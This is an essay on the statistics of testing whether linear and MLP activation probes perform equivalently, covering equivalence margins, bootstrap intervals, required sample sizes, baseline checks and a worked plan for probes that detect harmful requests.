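Suppose a linear probe gets 35 of 50 test texts right and an MLP gets 38. They disagree on seven texts, of which the MLP gets five right and the linear probe two. The difference is far from significant (p = 0.45 on a standard test), but the 90% confidence interval for the MLP's advantage runs from about −3 to +15 points. The experiment is too small to show either that the probes match or that the MLP is better.

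In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the probes' scores differ by at least a margin m, so the experimenter has to show that they match. Let Δ be the elaborate probe's score minus the linear probe's. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that Δ is at least m and one of the hypothesis that Δ is at most −m. If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the probes are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies between −m and m.

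Someone deciding whether a linear probe is good enough needs only the first test, since they wouldn't mind if the linear probe were better. The second test is still a useful check on the elaborate probe, because an MLP that does worse than the linear probe by more than the margin was probably badly trained.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because the conclusion can depend on it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. Researchers rarely declare a margin in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had a margin set beforehand.

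An equivalence test can also give the wrong answer if the probes are tuned unfairly. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested linear and MLP probes for equivalence on ten models. The probes predicted how badly a language model would do on each token, beyond what its stated confidence already showed. With matched training settings, the two kinds of probe were equivalent within 0.03 in rank correlation.

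Carmichael then tuned the MLP over 12 combinations of settings. On the seven models where the linear probe had found a clear signal, the tuned MLP beat it by 0.024 to 0.067, and by more than 0.03 on six of them. The paper describes only one setting for the linear probe, so this comparison favours the MLP, while the earlier comparison, made before tuning, may have understated the MLP's performance. Tuning both probes over the same number of trials would show which result is right.

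The margin in that test also had a weak justification. The scores of each model's three best layers differed by less than 0.015, and Carmichael doubled that bound to get 0.03. A margin should be based on how large a difference would change someone's choice of probe, but this one was based on how precise the measurement is. The linear probes scored between 0.17 and 0.29 on the seven models, so 0.03 was more than a tenth of even the highest score.

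A paired bootstrap can give the interval for AUROC, which has no simple formula for it. The researcher draws test texts at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, then computes both probes' AUROCs on that sample. After 10,000 repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the difference form the 90% interval. Using the same texts for both probes cancels much of the noise, since a hard text tends to lower both AUROCs. If the texts come in groups, the researcher should draw whole groups.

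### How many texts and how many datasets?

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n texts is √(p(1 − p)/n). On HaluEval-Wild, Beaglehole and colleagues had 50 test texts and accuracies around 70%, so the standard error is about 6.5 points, consistent with the variation of 5 to 9 points they report. On HaluEval's questions, they had 3,997 test texts and accuracies around 93%, so it is about 0.4 points. A one-point gain would be too small to detect in the first test but might be detectable in the second.

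When two probes are tested on the same n texts, the precision of the comparison depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on a share d of the texts, and the probes are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(d/n). Two probes can disagree often and still be equally accurate. Singh found 145 cases in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different items right.

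To have an 80% chance of passing both one-sided tests when the probes are truly equal, an experiment needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

test texts.

| Share of texts on which one probe is right and the other wrong | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,710 | 430 | 190 |
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 480 |
| 10% | 8,560 | 2,140 | 950 |

Singh's own formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282. That gives each test an 80% chance of success, but only a 60% chance that both succeed, so anyone who uses his tables should use about 39% more texts than they list. If the elaborate probe really is slightly better, the experiment needs even more. With 5% disagreement and a margin of one point, a true gap of half a point raises the number from 4,280 texts to about 12,400.

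To show whether the methods match across concepts, an experiment has to treat the dataset as the unit of analysis, because adding texts only makes the result for one dataset more precise. The researcher computes one difference per dataset and bases the interval on how much those differences vary. On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing linear regression with a recursive feature machine in the first stage of an all-layer detector raised mean F1 by 0.004 over seven tasks. The differences for individual tasks ranged from −0.042 to 0.032, so the 90% interval for the average runs from about −0.013 to 0.021. On Gemma-2-9B, the average gain was 0.029, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.055. If methods count as matching when their average F1 differs by less than 0.01, neither model's results would settle whether these two match.

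Random seeds are a third source of variation, but varying them can't replace varying the other two. Carmichael trained a linear probe on GPT-2 from 20 seeds, and the 95% interval for its score was only 0.001 wide. On Qwen2.5-7B, resampling the documents gave an interval of 0.215 to 0.270, which is 55 times as wide. Some models do need several seeds. On Qwen2.5-14B, four of seven seeds scored near 0.185 and the other three near 0.251. Running about five seeds and averaging their scores would make such a split visible, but the scores would still come from a single test set.

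### False alarms and unfamiliar data

Probes with similar AUROC may still differ in recall at the low false-positive rates that monitors need, so the experiment should also compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%. Researchers must set each probe's threshold on validation data rather than the test set, because operators can't see future traffic when they choose a threshold.

Setting a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate requires many harmless texts. If the validation set has only 500, the threshold depends on five false alarms, and the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 2%. With 10,000, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. Two probes whose thresholds were set on the same validation data may have different false-positive rates on the test set, so the results should include those rates alongside recall.

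The experiment also needs to test the probes on texts from sources not used in training or tuning, without changing the threshold. A linear and a nonlinear probe could perform equally well on familiar data, yet either could do worse than the other on new sources. Validation scores poorly predict which method will do best on such texts, so the experiment can compare two methods fixed in advance, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

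### Checking that the task is a real test

Two probes can tie because the task is so easy that almost any method would solve it, so each dataset needs a few simple baselines.

A classifier trained on word counts shows how much the probes could learn from vocabulary alone. If its score is within the margin of both probes' scores, the dataset is a weak test of how well they read activations. The experiment should also test classifiers that use other surface features, such as word length. Acharya and colleagues had models count how often a letter occurs in a word. Because they had balanced the answers, high counts came mostly from long words. Word length alone predicted the count with 44% accuracy, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common answer. In 14 of the 16 models, the probe did no better than the best predictor that used only such surface features.

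Matching the words by length left other shortcuts in the task. The queried letter alone still predicted the count with 46% accuracy, because "e" was the queried letter in about half of the words where that letter occurred three times. The number of repeated letters predicted the count with 59% accuracy. After Acharya and colleagues removed those shortcuts as well, probes beat the surface features in 14 models.

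Shuffled labels test the procedure itself. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns everything including the choice of layer, and scores the probe against the shuffled test labels. The average AUROC over many shuffles should be 0.5, and *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports 0.500 ± 0.003. A higher average reveals a leak. Picking the best of 32 layers by test score on 400 texts would give about 0.52, for example, if the layers' errors had a correlation of 0.9. (Control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise, serve a different purpose.)

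Asking the language model directly shows whether the task needs a probe. On HaluEval's questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 60.0% of the time when asked, while logistic regression on one of its layers was right 92.8%. On TruthGen, Gemma-2-9B had an F1 of 0.887 when asked, and the best detector built on its activations had 0.888. A tie between probes on TruthGen is weaker evidence that they match, because something else, such as label errors, may be limiting every method.

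The experiment also needs a task on which linear probes should do worse than MLPs. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included a design whose loss differed from the best of the others by 0.033, and its equivalence test, with a margin of 0.03, correctly did not count the two as equivalent. For probes, the label could be an exclusive or, such as "in French or about cooking, but not both", with all four combinations equally common. A model is unlikely to compute this label, so linear probes should do badly and MLPs should do well. If the MLPs also fail, they were poorly trained, and a tie on the real concepts would be weak evidence that linear probes match them.

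### A plan for harmful requests

Suppose a company wants to know whether linear probes detect harmful requests as well as MLPs do. It divides harmful requests into 40 categories, such as fraud, malware and stalking, and treats each category as one dataset.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Arms | The eight combinations of linear or MLP, one layer or all, and mean or attention pooling |
| Layers | Eight, evenly spaced, the same for every arm |
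| Labelled texts per category | 800 for training and tuning, 600 for testing, half of each harmful |
| Tuning | 64 trials per arm and category, by grouped cross-validation on the 800 texts |
| Seeds | Five per arm, with the AUROCs averaged |
| Ordinary prompts | 10,000 to set thresholds, 10,000 to measure false alarms |
| Unfamiliar data | A second test set per category, from a different source |
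| Margins | 0.01 in AUROC, 5 points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |

Half of each category consists of harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as questions about preventing fraud. The plan needs 56,000 labelled texts, plus the second test sets. The ordinary prompts take less work because reviewers only need to check those that a probe flags.

In each category, cross-validation picks the best of the four linear arms and the best of the four MLP arms. The main result is the average difference in test AUROC between these two across the 40 categories. Both sides get 256 trials and the same data. A second comparison is between the simplest arm, a mean-pooled linear probe on one layer, and the best MLP arm. The company could find that linear probes match MLP probes only when they use attention pooling or all the layers.

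The margin is 0.01 because the company could instead put its effort into collecting more positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that doubling a small number of positive examples raised AUROC by about 0.026, so a gain of less than 0.01 is probably not worth a more complicated probe.

If the differences vary between categories with a standard deviation of 0.02, the 90% interval for the average extends 0.005 on either side. The experiment then has about an 86% chance of showing a match if the probes are truly equal, and a 46% chance if the MLPs are better by 0.005. With only seven categories, the interval would extend 0.015 on either side, which is too wide to fit within the margin. A pilot on a few categories would show whether 0.02 is realistic.

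The company writes down how it will read each outcome before it runs the final test.

| 90% interval for the MLP's advantage in AUROC | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.004 to 0.007 | Match |
| 0.001 to 0.009 | Match, since the MLP is reliably better but by too little to matter |
| −0.001 to 0.012 | Undecided, so add categories |
| 0.012 to 0.023 | No match |
| −0.023 to −0.012 | The MLP is probably badly trained, so fix it and use new test texts |

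To claim a match, the company also needs the interval for recall to stay below 5 points and the AUROC on the unfamiliar data to pass with the same 0.01 margin. It drops any category where word counts alone come within 0.01 of both probes, and reports how many. If the MLPs don't clearly win on the French-or-cooking task, it makes no claim either way.

Linear probes may do much worse in one category even if the average difference is small. With 600 test texts, the difference within a single category has a standard error of roughly 0.006, so a gap of 0.03 would be easy to detect. But the largest of 40 noisy differences tends to be an overestimate, so the company should retest any category with a large gap on new texts. If the gap persists, the company can use an MLP for that category and linear probes for the rest.
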